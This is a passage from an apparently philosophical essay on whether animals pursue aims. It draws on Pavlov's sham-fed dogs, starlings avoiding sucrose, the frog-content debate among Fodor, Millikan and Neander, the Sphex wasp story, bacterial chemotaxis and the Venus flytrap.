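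In 2021 Amodio and colleagues tried to distinguish this last explanation from planning, using Eurasian jays, a related species. They designed their tests so that a bird planning for particular mornings would distribute its food differently from one making up for past shortages. In two experiments the jays showed neither pattern and spread their food about evenly over the available places. The work on scrub jays used a different species under different conditions, so this result doesn't refute it, but the evidence for planning still comes from a small number of birds.

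If the scrub jays were planning, their aim extended at least to the next morning. But they would still have been planning for a familiar food in a familiar room.

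## Dogs fed without digesting and starlings that avoid sugar

A jay may leave its nuts until the next morning, but a bird starts to digest food soon after swallowing it. So if jays can plan for breakfast, the delay before digestion doesn't rule it out as an aim. The harder problem is that a jay can notice digestion only by its effects, whereas it has seen and eaten nuts before. Experimenters can test how much these effects matter by letting an animal eat without digesting, or by changing how swallowed food affects it.

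### Eating without digesting

In the late nineteenth century, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov wanted to collect pure gastric juice, the acid fluid that the stomach makes, but he couldn't get it from a stomach full of food. As Gromova explains in *Ivan Pavlov's laboratories*, he and Ekaterina Shumova-Simanovskaya cut a dog's gullet and connected it to an opening in the neck, so that whatever the dog swallowed fell out. A tube drained the juice from its stomach. Physiologists call this *sham feeding*, although the dog really does chew and swallow.

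Visitors to Pavlov's laboratory recorded sessions in which the dogs ate for two or three hours while the food dropped from their necks and 200 to 300 cubic centimetres of juice flowed each hour. King's Collections describes the visitors' notes in *Trip to Pavlov's laboratory*.

Pavlov was mainly interested in what made the juice flow. In a demonstration that Fletcher reprinted in *The A. B.-Z. Of Our Own Nutrition*, he first tried stones, which drew no juice, and then gave the dog a sham meal to show that it was healthy. The first drop came after five minutes, and more than 15 cubic centimetres followed in the next five. But in *Period Of Occurrence And Importance Of The Psychic*, his lecture on what he called appetite juice, he reports that when someone put bread into a dog's stomach without the dog noticing, no juice came for hours. Pavlov thought this was because the dog had no eager desire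 for the food. When he cut the vagus nerves, which connect the brain with the gut, sham feeding no longer made the stomach produce acid.

So wanting food helps to start digestion. The juice flows because the dog wants the meat and has it in its mouth, but nothing suggests that the dog makes it flow in order to dissolve the meat. The juice is like the saliva of Vicki, the dog that kept salivating even though she lost the food by doing so.

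Dogs could still be eating in order to digest even if they eat for hours without digesting anything, just as a man who pours water into a bucket without noticing the hole in it is still trying to fill the bucket.

The opposite argument is that an animal's aim shows partly in when it stops eating. A sham-feeding dog doesn't stop after swallowing a normal meal, so perhaps it is seeking something that comes later. In *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981) diverted food from monkeys' stomachs, small intestines or both to find where the signals that end a meal arise. Tasting and swallowing weren't enough to keep meals to a normal size; food had to build up in the small intestine.

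Similarly, animals drink much more than they need when the water they swallow drains out, and many continue until they seem tired, according to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*. But air or an inflated balloon in the stomach also reduces drinking, although neither relieves a shortage of water.

These experiments show what ends a meal or a drink, which may differ from what the animal wants. A woman who reads in bed until she gets sleepy may be reading only because she likes the book. If she were reading in order to get sleepy, we would expect her to try something else on nights when reading didn't work. Likewise, a dog eating in order to fill its stomach might try a different food, or do something about the hole in its neck, once it noticed that it wasn't getting full. Pavlov's dogs kept eating, but this is only weak evidence that they weren't eating to fill their stomachs, since they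 had little else to try and may not have noticed anything wrong.

Experience changes how much animals eat in these experiments. For rats, researchers usually fit a tube that lets liquid food drain from the stomach as the rat drinks. *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet* notes that at their first sham meal, such rats drink about as much as they would if the food stayed in the stomach, and that they drink more only over further tests. This is probably because they have learned from earlier meals how filling such food is and need several sham meals to unlearn it.

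The same study found the reverse in rats that had undergone gastric bypass surgery, which reroutes food past most of the stomach. At their first meal of rich and varied food, these rats ate as much as rats without a bypass, and at a similar rate. That one meal was enough to make them go much longer without eating and eat smaller meals later.

What happens in the gut helps to end the present meal and changes how the animal treats that food next time. The change in later meals is better evidence that the animal aims to digest, because it looks like learning from success and failure.

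### Learning to like what nourishes

In *Effect of Diet on Preference and Intake of Sucrose*, researchers gave rats sham meals of sugar solution and checked that the stomach tubes were draining properly. Sugar leaking into the intestine could have taught the rats to like the drink more, and the researchers wanted to measure only how much the rats liked its taste.

The psychologist Anthony Sclafani reversed the method to study this kind of learning, and had animals digest food they hadn't tasted. In an experiment he published with Nissenbaum in 1988, rats drank flavoured water that contained no calories. When a rat drank one flavour, a pump sent a solution of partly broken-down starch through a tube into its stomach, and when it drank the other, the pump sent only water. Given a choice, the rats strongly preferred the flavour that had come with starch, and they kept preferring it after the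 starch stopped.

The starch changed what the rats wanted, but that doesn't show that they wanted starch in their stomachs. Suppose a woman came to like the taste of coffee because caffeine used to perk her up, and she now drinks decaffeinated coffee in the evening just for the taste. Caffeine explains why she wants coffee, but she isn't drinking it to get caffeine. A student who drinks coffee to stay awake would find decaffeinated coffee useless. *A result can shape what an animal wants without being what it wants*, and the same is true of a machine whose behaviour has been shaped by training.

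Sclafani and Nissenbaum's rats kept choosing the flavour after the starch had stopped, which is more like what the woman did than what the student did. This is suggestive but not decisive, because the rats may not have noticed the change.

More recent work on gut signals makes the difference between the two easier to see. In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference* (2020), Tan and colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar and an artificial sweetener. The mice came to drink mostly the sugar, and so did mice that couldn't taste sweetness. The preference depended on a gut-to-brain nerve pathway that responds to sugar but not to the sweetener. It didn't develop when the researchers silenced the pathway, and when they activated the pathway artificially, mice came to prefer a drink they had previously liked less.

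Zukerman, Ackroff and Sclafani reported in 2013 that mice learned to prefer a flavour if it came with a substance that resembles glucose but gives the body no energy. The immediate cause of this preference is a signal from the gut. The signal is normally a fairly good sign of nourishment, and its function is presumably to guide animals to nourishing food.

If the mouse feels anything when the pathway is active, it may want the signal itself, as some people want the glow that follows a drink. But nerves could also make a flavour more attractive without producing any feeling for the mouse to want.

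Vitamins are a particularly clear case because rats don't know what they are. Garcia (1981), an American psychologist who studied how animals learn about food, describes how rats short of thiamine (vitamin B1) drank more saccharin solution if they received thiamine some time after drinking it. It seems absurd to say they drank it in order to get thiamine, although the thiamine explains why they drank more.

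### Jays that have eaten a monarch

Bad effects can have the same kind of influence. The best-known example is the blue jay that has eaten a monarch butterfly. Monarch caterpillars eat milkweed, which contains poisons that affect the heart, and some of the poison stays in their bodies when they become butterflies.

To show that the poison came from the plant, the biologist Lincoln Brower needed monarchs that had never eaten milkweed. Agrawal (2017), in *Monarchs and Milkweed*, describes how he got them. Brower tried to raise thousands of caterpillars on cabbage, which they hardly recognise as food, and moved them back to milkweed when they were close to death. By the fifth generation he had a few adults that had eaten only cabbage. He then gave wild-caught jays one of four foods:

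- monarchs raised on a tropical milkweed that contains the poisons
- monarchs raised on cabbage
- monarchs raised on *Gonolobus*, a related vine
- mealworms

Only the monarchs raised on the tropical milkweed made the jays vomit, usually within twelve minutes. Brower had expected the monarchs raised on *Gonolobus* to do so too, but a chemist found none of the poisons in that vine. Brower, van Brower and Corvino published the results in *Plant poisons in a terrestrial food chain* (1967). A follow-up, *Ecological Chemistry and the Palatability Spectrum* (1968), reported that, by its measure, monarchs raised on one poisonous plant were six times as likely to cause vomiting as those raised on another.

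Leibach writes in *The Case Of The Barfing Blue Jay* that after vomiting once from eating a monarch, a jay refuses monarchs on sight. The jay may be refusing them in order not to be sick, or the vomiting may have made orange wings repellent, so that the jay no longer wants the butterfly and gives no thought to what would happen if it ate one. The refusal looks the same either way. The viceroy, a less poisonous butterfly with similar colouring, benefits in both cases, because the jay judges by the wings alone. Leibach adds that some predators peck or nibble at a monarch first and eat it if it tastes clean. These predators use taste to tell butterflies apart, but they could be avoiding either sickness or just a bitter taste.

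In people, sickness can make a food repellent even to someone who doesn't blame the food. The psychologist Martin Seligman ate steak with sauce béarnaise one evening and was violently ill that night. He soon had good reason to think the cause was stomach flu, but he couldn't stand the sauce afterwards. The illness had changed what he wanted. He wasn't avoiding the sauce to stay well, since he didn't believe it would make him ill.

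Animals often connect sickness with what they have recently eaten, even after a long delay. Garcia reports that rats came to dislike a taste when they fell ill 30 minutes after tasting it. In 1966, he and Koelling had let rats lick a spout that gave flavoured water and set off a light and a noise. Rats that fell ill afterwards avoided the flavour, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise. This selective learning helps an animal learn which foods are bad for it. Natural selection could have produced it even if rats have no conception of what food does inside their bodies.

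### Starlings, waxwings and the wrong sugar

The case of European starlings is closer to that of the thrush and its berry. Martínez del Rio and Stevens found in 1989 that starlings lack the enzyme that splits sucrose (table sugar) into glucose and fructose. Undigested sucrose draws water into the gut, which causes diarrhoea and can kill the bird. American robins have the same deficiency, and Brugger and Nelms reported in 1991 that they too avoid sucrose. Starlings may be able to taste that a fruit is sweet, but they don't seem to taste which sugar it contains.

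In *Color, Size, and Location of Artificial Fruits Affect Sucrose Avoidance* (1995), Avery, Decker and colleagues gave twelve starlings small red and green fruits made of agar jelly. Each bird had three hours a day with 20 fruits of each colour. For the first two days, all the fruits contained glucose and fructose, which starlings digest easily. The researchers then added sucrose to one colour for eight birds, the colour each bird had tended to eat more of, and to both colours for the other four. After four days with sucrose, all the fruits were free of it again for three more days.

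| Fruits with sucrose on days 3 to 6 | Green share of fruits eaten, days 1–2 | Days 3–6 | Days 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 53% | 26% | 9% |
| Red | 32% | 56% | 99% |
| Both | 48% | 21% | 49% |

Once the sucrose was gone, the birds in the first two groups avoided the bad colour even more strongly than before, although the researchers had expected them to go back to their original colour. In the group that had sucrose in both colours, two of the four birds almost stopped eating the fruits and didn't start again when the fruits became harmless, while the other two soon ate as much as they had at the start.

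A starling that avoided red fruits in order to digest its food well would have had no reason to avoid them once they were harmless. But the birds that had learned to avoid red ate hardly any red fruits in the last three days, so they had little chance to discover the change. Avoiding red was also quite sensible, since they could eat green fruits instead at no disadvantage. The results therefore fit an aim of staying well about as easily as they fit a simple dislike of red. Each group had only four birds, and those in the first group had hardly favoured green to begin with, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

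The experiment does show that a colour can become attractive or unattractive to a bird because of what happened in its gut. The starling can't identify sucrose by sight or taste, or perceive that it lacks an enzyme, but it can see red. As with the tracer in the thrush's berry, we can say that the bird avoids the red fruits, which for several days were also the fruits it couldn't digest. But avoiding fruits it can't digest isn't the bird's aim, and by the last three days it wasn't what the bird was doing either.

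The cedar waxwing, another fruit-eater, can digest sucrose but extracts only about 60 per cent of the energy, compared with 90 per cent from glucose and fructose. Avery and colleagues found that waxwings preferred the more digestible fruits and, when the colours were the same, could learn to identify them by the position of a cup. Waxwings whose fruits all contained sucrose ate more than the others. With the smaller fruits, they averaged 35.8 an hour, compared with 24.4 for birds whose fruits were all easily digestible.

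This is a more serious challenge to the idea that a bird feeds only to get the berry. The waxwings ate more to make up for poor digestion, much as the thrush changes the angle of its peck to make up for a gust of wind. So the behavioural goal of a waxwing's feeding seems to include a supply of sugar in the blood, which an observer would miss by watching only the pecks.

But a behavioural goal doesn't have to be an aim. Avery and colleagues explain that waxwings with low blood sugar stay hungry, and a hungry bird eats. The waxwing needs only an appetite for fruit that lasts until its blood sugar rises. There are also limits to how much it can compensate. The researchers estimated that a waxwing would need 167 sucrose blueberries a day to maintain its weight but could eat only 90 to 100. (By the same estimate, it would need 111 ordinary blueberries, which is also too many, so the calculation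 must be rough.)

Hummingbirds have the opposite preference to starlings. Martinez del Rio (1990), in *Sugar Preferences in Hummingbirds*, tested three Mexican species, and all preferred sucrose to glucose, fructose or a mixture of the two. The flowers they pollinate produce nectar rich in sucrose. Hummingbirds can taste the difference between sugars, so their preference may owe more to evolution and less to individual experience. Digestion can affect what a bird wants through evolution or through the bird's own experience, and the bird doesn't have to want digestion in either case.

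### What an aim of digesting would look like

Some people can't digest milk sugar because they have too little of the enzyme that splits it. A woman with this condition may take an enzyme tablet before eating ice cream but not before eating sorbet, and if one brand didn't work, she would try another. She takes the tablet in order to digest the milk sugar. She may care only about avoiding cramps, but she intends to avoid them by digesting the sugar, because she knows how the tablet works. An animal that could feel cramps but knew nothing about digestion could share her aim of avoiding cramps without sharing her aim of digesting the sugar.

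This makes it hard to get evidence that an animal aims to digest. The animal would have to treat digestion as distinct from feeling well, or from the taste and texture of what it swallows. Doing something that helps its digestion isn't enough, even if it does so because it has felt better afterwards.

One of Pavlov's dogs shows how much an animal can do without this. Pavlov's *The Work of the Digestive Glands* (1902) describes a dog whose pancreas he had connected to an opening in its belly. The digestive juice leaked out and ate into its skin, and treatment didn't help. One morning Pavlov found beside the dog a heap of mortar that it had torn from the wall. He chained the dog in another part of the room, and by the next morning it had done the same there. Its belly was dry, and the skin was healing. Once Pavlov gave it a bed of sand, it stopped tearing at the wall.

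He credited the dog with common sense, and he may have been right. The dog may have damaged the wall by accident the first time, but it did so again in a new place and stopped when it had sand, as we would expect if it wanted something dry to lie on. It knew nothing about pancreatic juice and didn't need to, because it could feel its sore skin and the relief.

Sheep provide the best experimental evidence of this kind. In *Sheep self-medicate when challenged with illness-inducing foods* (2006), Villalba, Provenza and Shaw gave lambs three foods that upset them in different ways, including one that contained tannins, which interfere with the digestion of protein. Some lambs received a suitable remedy after each food. Others received the same foods and remedies, but not in combinations that brought relief. When the lambs later had a choice of remedies, those that had experienced relief tended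 to choose the one that suited what they had just eaten, while the others didn't.

The lambs chose different remedies depending on what was wrong with them, so they weren't eating the remedies just for the taste. But each lamb may have learned only that a particular food makes it feel better when it feels a particular way. An experimenter could test this by giving lambs a drug that eased their discomfort without improving their digestion. If they came to choose the drug as readily as the remedies, relief would be a better description of their aim than digestion. By contrast, a drug that only eased discomfort would not satisfy the patient who was eating to put on weight.

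Wild chimpanzees sometimes fold rough, hairy leaves and swallow them whole. The leaves seem to carry intestinal worms out of the body, and they work because they pass through undigested. The simplest explanation is that an irritated gut makes chimpanzees want to swallow rough things, or that they copy other members of the group. Healthy captive chimpanzees have also swallowed such leaves whole, which suggests that the habit can start without any medical purpose. The evidence for a medical purpose would be better if a chimpanzee sought out the leaves only when it had worms, kept swallowing them until the worms were gone, and switched to a different plant when the leaves failed. Even then, it might only be trying to relieve the pain in its gut.

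A bird that swallows grit is closer to the woman with the tablet, because grit has no food value. But swallowing a stone reveals little about why an animal does it. Pavlov had a dog that would take stones from someone's hand and swallow them. He thought it did this because it had learned from earlier experiments what people wanted. If a pigeon simply has an appetite for grit, the appetite may grow when its gizzard has too little. This would explain why it takes more when it needs more, just as low blood sugar explains why the waxwing eats more fruit.

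To test whether pigeons swallow grit in order to grind their food, and not just from an appetite for grit, an experimenter could let them learn about two foods, whole seeds and the same seeds ground to powder, and then show them which they were about to get. A pigeon that swallowed grit in order to grind its food should take some before whole seeds and leave it before powder, even if its gizzard was equally empty both times. It should also lose interest in grit that crumbled as soon as it got wet, even if that grit looked and felt right in the bill. If the pigeon took as much grit before powder as before whole seeds, an appetite for grit would be enough to explain its behavior.

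## The frog, the wasp, the bacterium and the flytrap

The pigeon in that experiment would have to learn which of two foods needed grinding. Many creatures feed without learning anything so complicated, and biologists still say that they do things in order to feed. A frog may have only a *minimal mind*, which perceives and has some control of the frog's behaviour but does little or no reasoning or planning. Bacteria and Venus flytraps don't have a nervous system. If "in order to feed" is true of them as well, the phrase can't always describe an aim.

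### Which result is the frog after?

A frog may sit still for a long time, then flick out its tongue and swallow a passing fly. In "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded signals in the nerve fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. One kind of fibre responded strongly when a small dark object moved about in the frog's view, but not when only the background moved. The researchers also noted that a frog surrounded by food will starve if none of it moves. But it will snap at a small pellet that someone moves past it.

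Around a pond, most small dark moving things are insects, and most insects are food. So a successful snap usually gets the frog a small dark moving thing, a fly and food all at once. Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these the frog is trying to catch.

We can't tell by watching a frog snap at a pellet whether it was after a small dark moving thing and got one, or was after a fly and made a mistake. The test that we applied to the thrush and the tracer favours the first answer, since a difference that the frog can't detect doesn't affect what it does. But a woman who can't tell margarine from butter may still want butter. She would put the margarine back if she read the label, whereas nothing comparable could correct the frog.

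The frog's evolutionary history also doesn't settle whether its snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark things. Frogs that snapped at small dark moving things had more offspring, and those things were mostly flies. Jerry Fodor, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), argued that natural selection can't favour catching flies over catching small dark things, because in the frogs' surroundings a mechanism that does one does the other. We might reply that being food made the difference, since catching small dark things helped frogs only because the things were nourishing, but frogs also caught nourishing things only because these were small, dark and moving.

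Fodor's own answer compares two hypothetical cases. If frogs stopped snapping at small dark moving things, they would no longer snap at flies. But if flies turned white, frogs would ignore them and go on snapping at small dark things. The response to flies therefore depends on the response to small dark things, but not vice versa. Fodor concluded that the signal in the frog's brain is about small dark things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't making a mistake.

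In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan starts with the parts of the frog that use the signal. The tongue, throat and gut can nourish the frog in the normal way only if there is food where the signal directs the tongue. She therefore argues that the signal stands for food, even though the frog's eye can't detect whether something is nourishing. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake.

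Karen Neander asked instead what the frog's visual system is supposed to respond to. If a frog ignored small dark moving things, we would suspect something was wrong with its eyes or brain, but both are working properly when it snaps at a pellet. Neander also drew on experiments in which Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of card past toads. The toads hunted strips that moved lengthwise, like worms, but mostly ignored the same strips turned on end and moved sideways. To explain how the toad's brain sorts these strips, we have to mention their shape and movement, but not whether they are nourishing.

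Fred Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field guides these bacteria downwards, away from oxygen that would harm them. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them up towards the oxygen. We could say that the bacterium's magnets have misrepresented where it is safe, or that they have correctly indicated the direction of the magnetic field. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske argued that nothing about such a simple system settles which description is right. He thought there is a definite answer only when a creature can learn new signs of the same thing, because then no fixed list of stimuli covers what it responds to.

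| Philosopher | What the frog's signal stands for | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Nothing definite, if the frog has one fixed response and can't learn new signs | No definite answer |
| Fodor | A small dark moving thing | No |
| Millikan | Food | Yes |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | No |

Millikan and Neander disagree less than they appear to in the table. Millikan asks what has to be present for the whole sequence of snapping, swallowing and digesting to work, while Neander asks what the frog's eye and brain are there to pick out. The answer to Millikan's question can be "food" even if the answer to Neander's is "small dark moving things".

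If the frog has an aim, Neander's answer describes it better, because an aim has to guide the animal's behaviour through what it perceives or knows. Millikan's answer covers what has to be true for snapping to be useful, including that the frog has a working gut.

However, "small dark moving things" may be too broad a description for some of these animals. In 1960 the biologists Jane and Lincoln Brower and a colleague gave toads live bumblebees. Toads that had been stung began to refuse bumblebees and many of the harmless flies that look like them. Toads that had eaten bumblebees without stings showed no such aversion. So a toad's experience can change which small dark moving things it attacks. But as with the jays that refused monarch butterflies, the refusal alone doesn't reveal an aim.

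### Plankton, light and fish

Larry Wright's plankton, which change their depth each day, raise a similar problem, because the goal of their movement is constant light, but that isn't its function. Okasha replies, in part, that a goal is useful if it leads to a useful result. This reply also applies to the frog. If getting food helped frogs survive, so did catching the small dark things that were food, and we could call either one the function of snapping.

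This reply is only partly satisfactory, because a frog that catches a pellet has completed the first step but gets no benefit. Even if it is partly a matter of convention which step we call the function, catching small dark things was useful to frogs only when nourishment followed.

Later work on plankton also suggests that their goal is less simple than Wright supposed. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* make daily journeys of this kind. There is more food near the surface, but fish can see them there in daylight. When the water contains chemicals that fish give off, many water fleas spend the day deeper, in dimmer light. So their goal can't just be to keep the light at one fixed level, because the level they settle for varies with the chemicals in the water.

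If an experimenter adds these chemicals to a tank without fish, the water fleas may still go deeper. They do so "in order to avoid fish" in the sense that avoiding fish is the function of the response. But light and the chemicals guide their movement, and they may never have met a fish.

### When a single mechanism is enough

The water fleas respond to several things at once, while the frog's snap seems to depend on one kind of stimulus. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks this sort of difference matters. Under his "unity condition", we can explain what an animal does by its thoughts and wants only if the explanation brings together behaviour that no single mechanism covers.

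Suppose we say that a fox does what it thinks will get it food. It may run, dig, leap or keep still, in response to sights, smells or sounds. These stimuli have little in common except that each is evidence that the fox could get food by doing something, and the movements have little in common except that each is likely to get it food. We can explain all these cases by saying that the fox wants food, but not by saying that one kind of stimulus causes one kind of movement. Knowing that the fox wants food also lets us predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we can't predict which movements it will make.

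Bennett contrasts this with a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. It is plausible at first that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. But if a fairly simple mechanism turned out to connect the fly's nearness and position with the tongue's movement, Bennett thinks sensible people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop explaining the movement by the chameleon's thoughts and wants.

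We also have to describe stimuli as the animal detects them. If a creature seems to recognise frightened animals in many different situations but responds to the same smell in all of them, Bennett would count only one kind of stimulus.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal could surely have just one way of catching flies and still be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that this depends on what prompts the movement. If the animal makes the same movement in response to many different clues, it can meet his condition. If it responds to only one kind of stimulus, he sees no good reason to credit it with thoughts and wants. He also denies that an animal could lose its wants because scientists discovered how it works, since his condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it.

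By this rule, the frog's snap taken alone doesn't need a goal explanation. But before they snap, toads also turn towards prey and walk up to it, and Thomas Collett found in the early 1980s that they would walk round a fence to reach a worm on the other side. It is less obvious that one simple mechanism explains all of this behaviour. Bennett says his condition is a matter of degree, so he could allow that a toad wants the worm in a modest sense.

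His rule is more convincing as advice about when an explanation is worth giving than as a test of whether an animal has an aim. He argues that chemical explanations go deeper and apply more widely, so an explanation by wants has to add something they lack. But a simple mechanism behind the chameleon's tongue might be how a simple kind of wanting works. To rule that out, we would need to know more about the chameleon, such as whether it stops catching flies when full or learns to avoid bad ones.

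### The wasp that was supposed to repeat herself forever

Philosophers often use a digger wasp called *Sphex* as proof that insects only seem to have purposes. In the usual version, the wasp paralyses a cricket for her young to eat and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. An experimenter supposedly did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. McAdam's example of a wasp with a fixed routine belongs to the same tradition.

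Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces this version to a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the writer Douglas Hofstadter made it famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book, went on in the same paragraph to describe a wasp that did change her behaviour, but Wooldridge left this out.

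The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre had devised the test and reported it in 1879. His own results were mixed. In the first colony he tested, all the wasps kept repeating the visit. In another colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repeats, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who disagreed with Fabre about how fixed instincts are, tried the test on a different species of wasp. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann repeated it in the twentieth century.

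| Who moved the prey | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, several colonies | Some wasps repeated the visit for as long as he went on, one of them forty times; others soon dragged the cricket straight in |
| The Peckhams | One American *Sphex* | Dragged the grasshopper in after four repeats, then four on another day, then seven |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before dragging the caterpillar in |
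| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repeats |
| Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Twelve repeated all fifteen visits, ten broke off and dragged the prey in, five stopped looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons |

Not every wasp shows the famous repetition, though in Brockmann's study it was slightly more common than breaking out of the loop. Going back in may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey, and they would need another way of turning if they skipped the visit. Brockmann thought that the repeated visits helped wasps avoid getting the prey stuck in the burrow.

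Teschner also watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep, sandy slope, where caterpillars tend to slide away without an experimenter moving them. The wasp lost her caterpillar six times as she turned to grab it. On the seventh attempt, she held it by its middle, pulled it up above the hole and used her legs to stop it sliding while she turned. This looks much more like pursuing a result than going through a routine.

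Keijzer suggests that people keep repeating the story partly because both sides of an argument can use it, some to show how different human minds are from insects' and others to suggest that human minds may be just as mechanical. He also thinks it triggers our automatic tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents. The wasp looks like an agent until someone moves the cricket, and then it suddenly stops looking like one. But a creature can be rigid about one step and flexible about the rest. If a person always checked the front door twice before going shopping, we wouldn't conclude that she didn't want food.

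We learn more about the wasp's aims from how she stocks the nest. *Ammophila adriaansei* brings caterpillars to several nests over a number of days. On some visits she just enters the nest, without bringing a caterpillar. Baerends and his future wife replaced natural nests with plaster ones so they could change what the wasp found on these visits. How many caterpillars she brought afterwards depended on how much her larva had grown and how many caterpillars were left. A single visit could affect what she did for the rest of that day and even the next.

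A nest with enough caterpillars is therefore a good candidate for this wasp's behavioural goal. It may also be her aim, since something she perceived earlier guides her hunting when the nest is out of sight, much as John Searle's cat waits for a bird it can no longer see. It is harder to say that she aims to feed her young, because she responds to the larva's growth but may have no idea what the caterpillars do for it. The *Sphex* in the story has even less chance to find out, since she closes the burrow and never comes back. Both wasps stock their burrows in order to feed their young, in the sense that feeding them is the function of the behaviour.

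### Swimming towards sugar that is no use

An aim is harder still to find in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut. It swims towards some chemicals, many of them foods. The biochemist Julius Adler wanted to know whether it detects the chemicals themselves or the energy it gets from them. In experiments he reported in "Chemoreceptors in Bacteria" (1969), he dipped thin glass tubes of different solutions into liquid containing bacteria and later counted the bacteria that had swum in.

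He found that the two things could come apart:

- Bacteria that had lost the ability to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Bacteria also swam towards some related chemicals that they couldn't use.
- Several chemicals that the bacteria could use well, such as glycerol, attracted few or none of them.
- Some mutants could use galactose but weren't attracted to it.

Adler concluded that bacteria have receptors for particular chemicals and don't have to break a chemical down to detect it. This is like the tracer experiment, except that the bacterium responds to the chemical and not to its food value. In nature, galactose usually benefits bacteria, but they swim towards it even when it doesn't.

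A bacterium can move towards sugar without knowing where it is. It swims roughly straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical has been rising over the last few seconds, it delays the next tumble, so it spends more time swimming towards the source than away from it and gradually gets closer. If an experimenter moves the source, the bacteria will usually drift towards its new position. Reaching a higher concentration is therefore a behavioural goal, and its function is presumably to find food, but the bacterium doesn't need an aim to behave this way.

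In 1997 researchers added to Adler's results by showing that *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to changes in the cell's own energy supply. When these receptors control its swimming, the bacterium is responding to something much closer to being fed, as the cedar waxwing did when low blood sugar kept it eating. We can include this internal state in a fuller account of the bacterium's behavioural goal without having to say that it wants energy.

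Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, argues that very simple organisms can act without representing anything. He takes an action to be coordinated, functional behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities rather than from one of its parts. One of his examples is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs. When it eats, it turns so that the opening it feeds through faces the food. This involves the whole organism, so eating can be an action of the paramecium, whereas moving proteins across its membrane is only a process within it.

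We drew the same distinction between a thrush eating a berry and its gut digesting the pulp. It doesn't require us to attribute beliefs or intentions to the paramecium. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge says that there is an anatomical continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision. But he thinks that perception, which represents things, is still a distinctive kind of psychological state.

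Burge's notion of "central capacities" is much clearer for animals with brains. In a thrush, the central nervous system coordinates pecking. A paramecium has no such system, and its nucleus helps to regulate nearly everything in the cell, including processes that Burge doesn't regard as actions. *E. coli* doesn't even have a nucleus. It still seems right to say that the paramecium turns towards its food, but that its membrane, rather than the whole creature, lets proteins through. But in saying so we seem to rely on a prior sense of what the whole creature does, which the reference to central capacities doesn't explain.

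The philosopher Fermin Fulda argues that bacteria are agents even though they have no cognition. Djedovic's *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (2020) develops a similar view. On this account, an agent has goals it can reliably reach in more than one way, a range of things it can do, and surroundings that offer it opportunities. For a bacterium, one opportunity might be a place with more sugar. Simple agents respond directly to what their surroundings offer, while agents with minds can also *take* their surroundings to be a certain way, sometimes mistakenly.

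This view fits the bacterium's swimming well, but it doesn't easily explain the bacterium's response to sugars it can't use. These sugars offer it no food, so it can't be responding directly to an opportunity to feed. A defender could say that it responds to something that normally offers food. But then even a simple agent can respond wrongly to its surroundings. If we don't want to say that the bacterium *takes* the sugar to be food, we need to explain how its error differs from the mistakes of creatures with minds.

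Some non-living materials also behave in ways that look purposeful. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses self-propelled materials that can follow gradients, avoid obstacles and coordinate as a group. In 2010 the chemist István Lagzi and colleagues got a drop of oil to move through a small maze by following a gradient of acidity. So following a gradient isn't enough to make something an agent. Djedovic and Fulda can answer that a bacterium's swimming helps it maintain itself as a living thing, whereas reaching the end of the maze doesn't benefit the oil. This difference is real, but it concerns what the movement is good for and doesn't give the bacterium an aim.

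Field theory, another recent approach, puts the source of direction outside the organism. According to *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), it holds that things behave in a goal-directed way when something larger that contains them influences what they do. Its example is a dung beetle, which has to get its ball of dung away from rivals without accidentally circling back to the pile. A bacterium in a chemical gradient also fits this description, but a marble in a bowl seems to fit it too. The theory may explain how a thing keeps returning to its course, but it needs something more to distinguish creatures that pursue results from objects that merely end up somewhere.

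### A plant that counts touches

The Venus flytrap grows in poor soil, so it catches insects to get nutrients such as nitrogen. It gets its energy from sunlight, as other green plants do. The trap is a leaf with two lobes and a few stiff hairs on its inner surface. When an insect bends a hair, an electrical signal passes through the trap.

In 2016 Jennifer Böhm and colleagues reported how many of these signals a trap needs before it begins to prepare for digestion. They bent the hairs themselves, so they could control the number exactly. Together with earlier work, their results give roughly this sequence:

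1. After one touch, the trap stays open.
2. If a second touch follows within about half a minute, the trap snaps shut. Two touches also activate the plant's signalling system for a touch hormone, jasmonic acid.
3. After more than three signals, the trap switches on genes for enzymes that break down prey.
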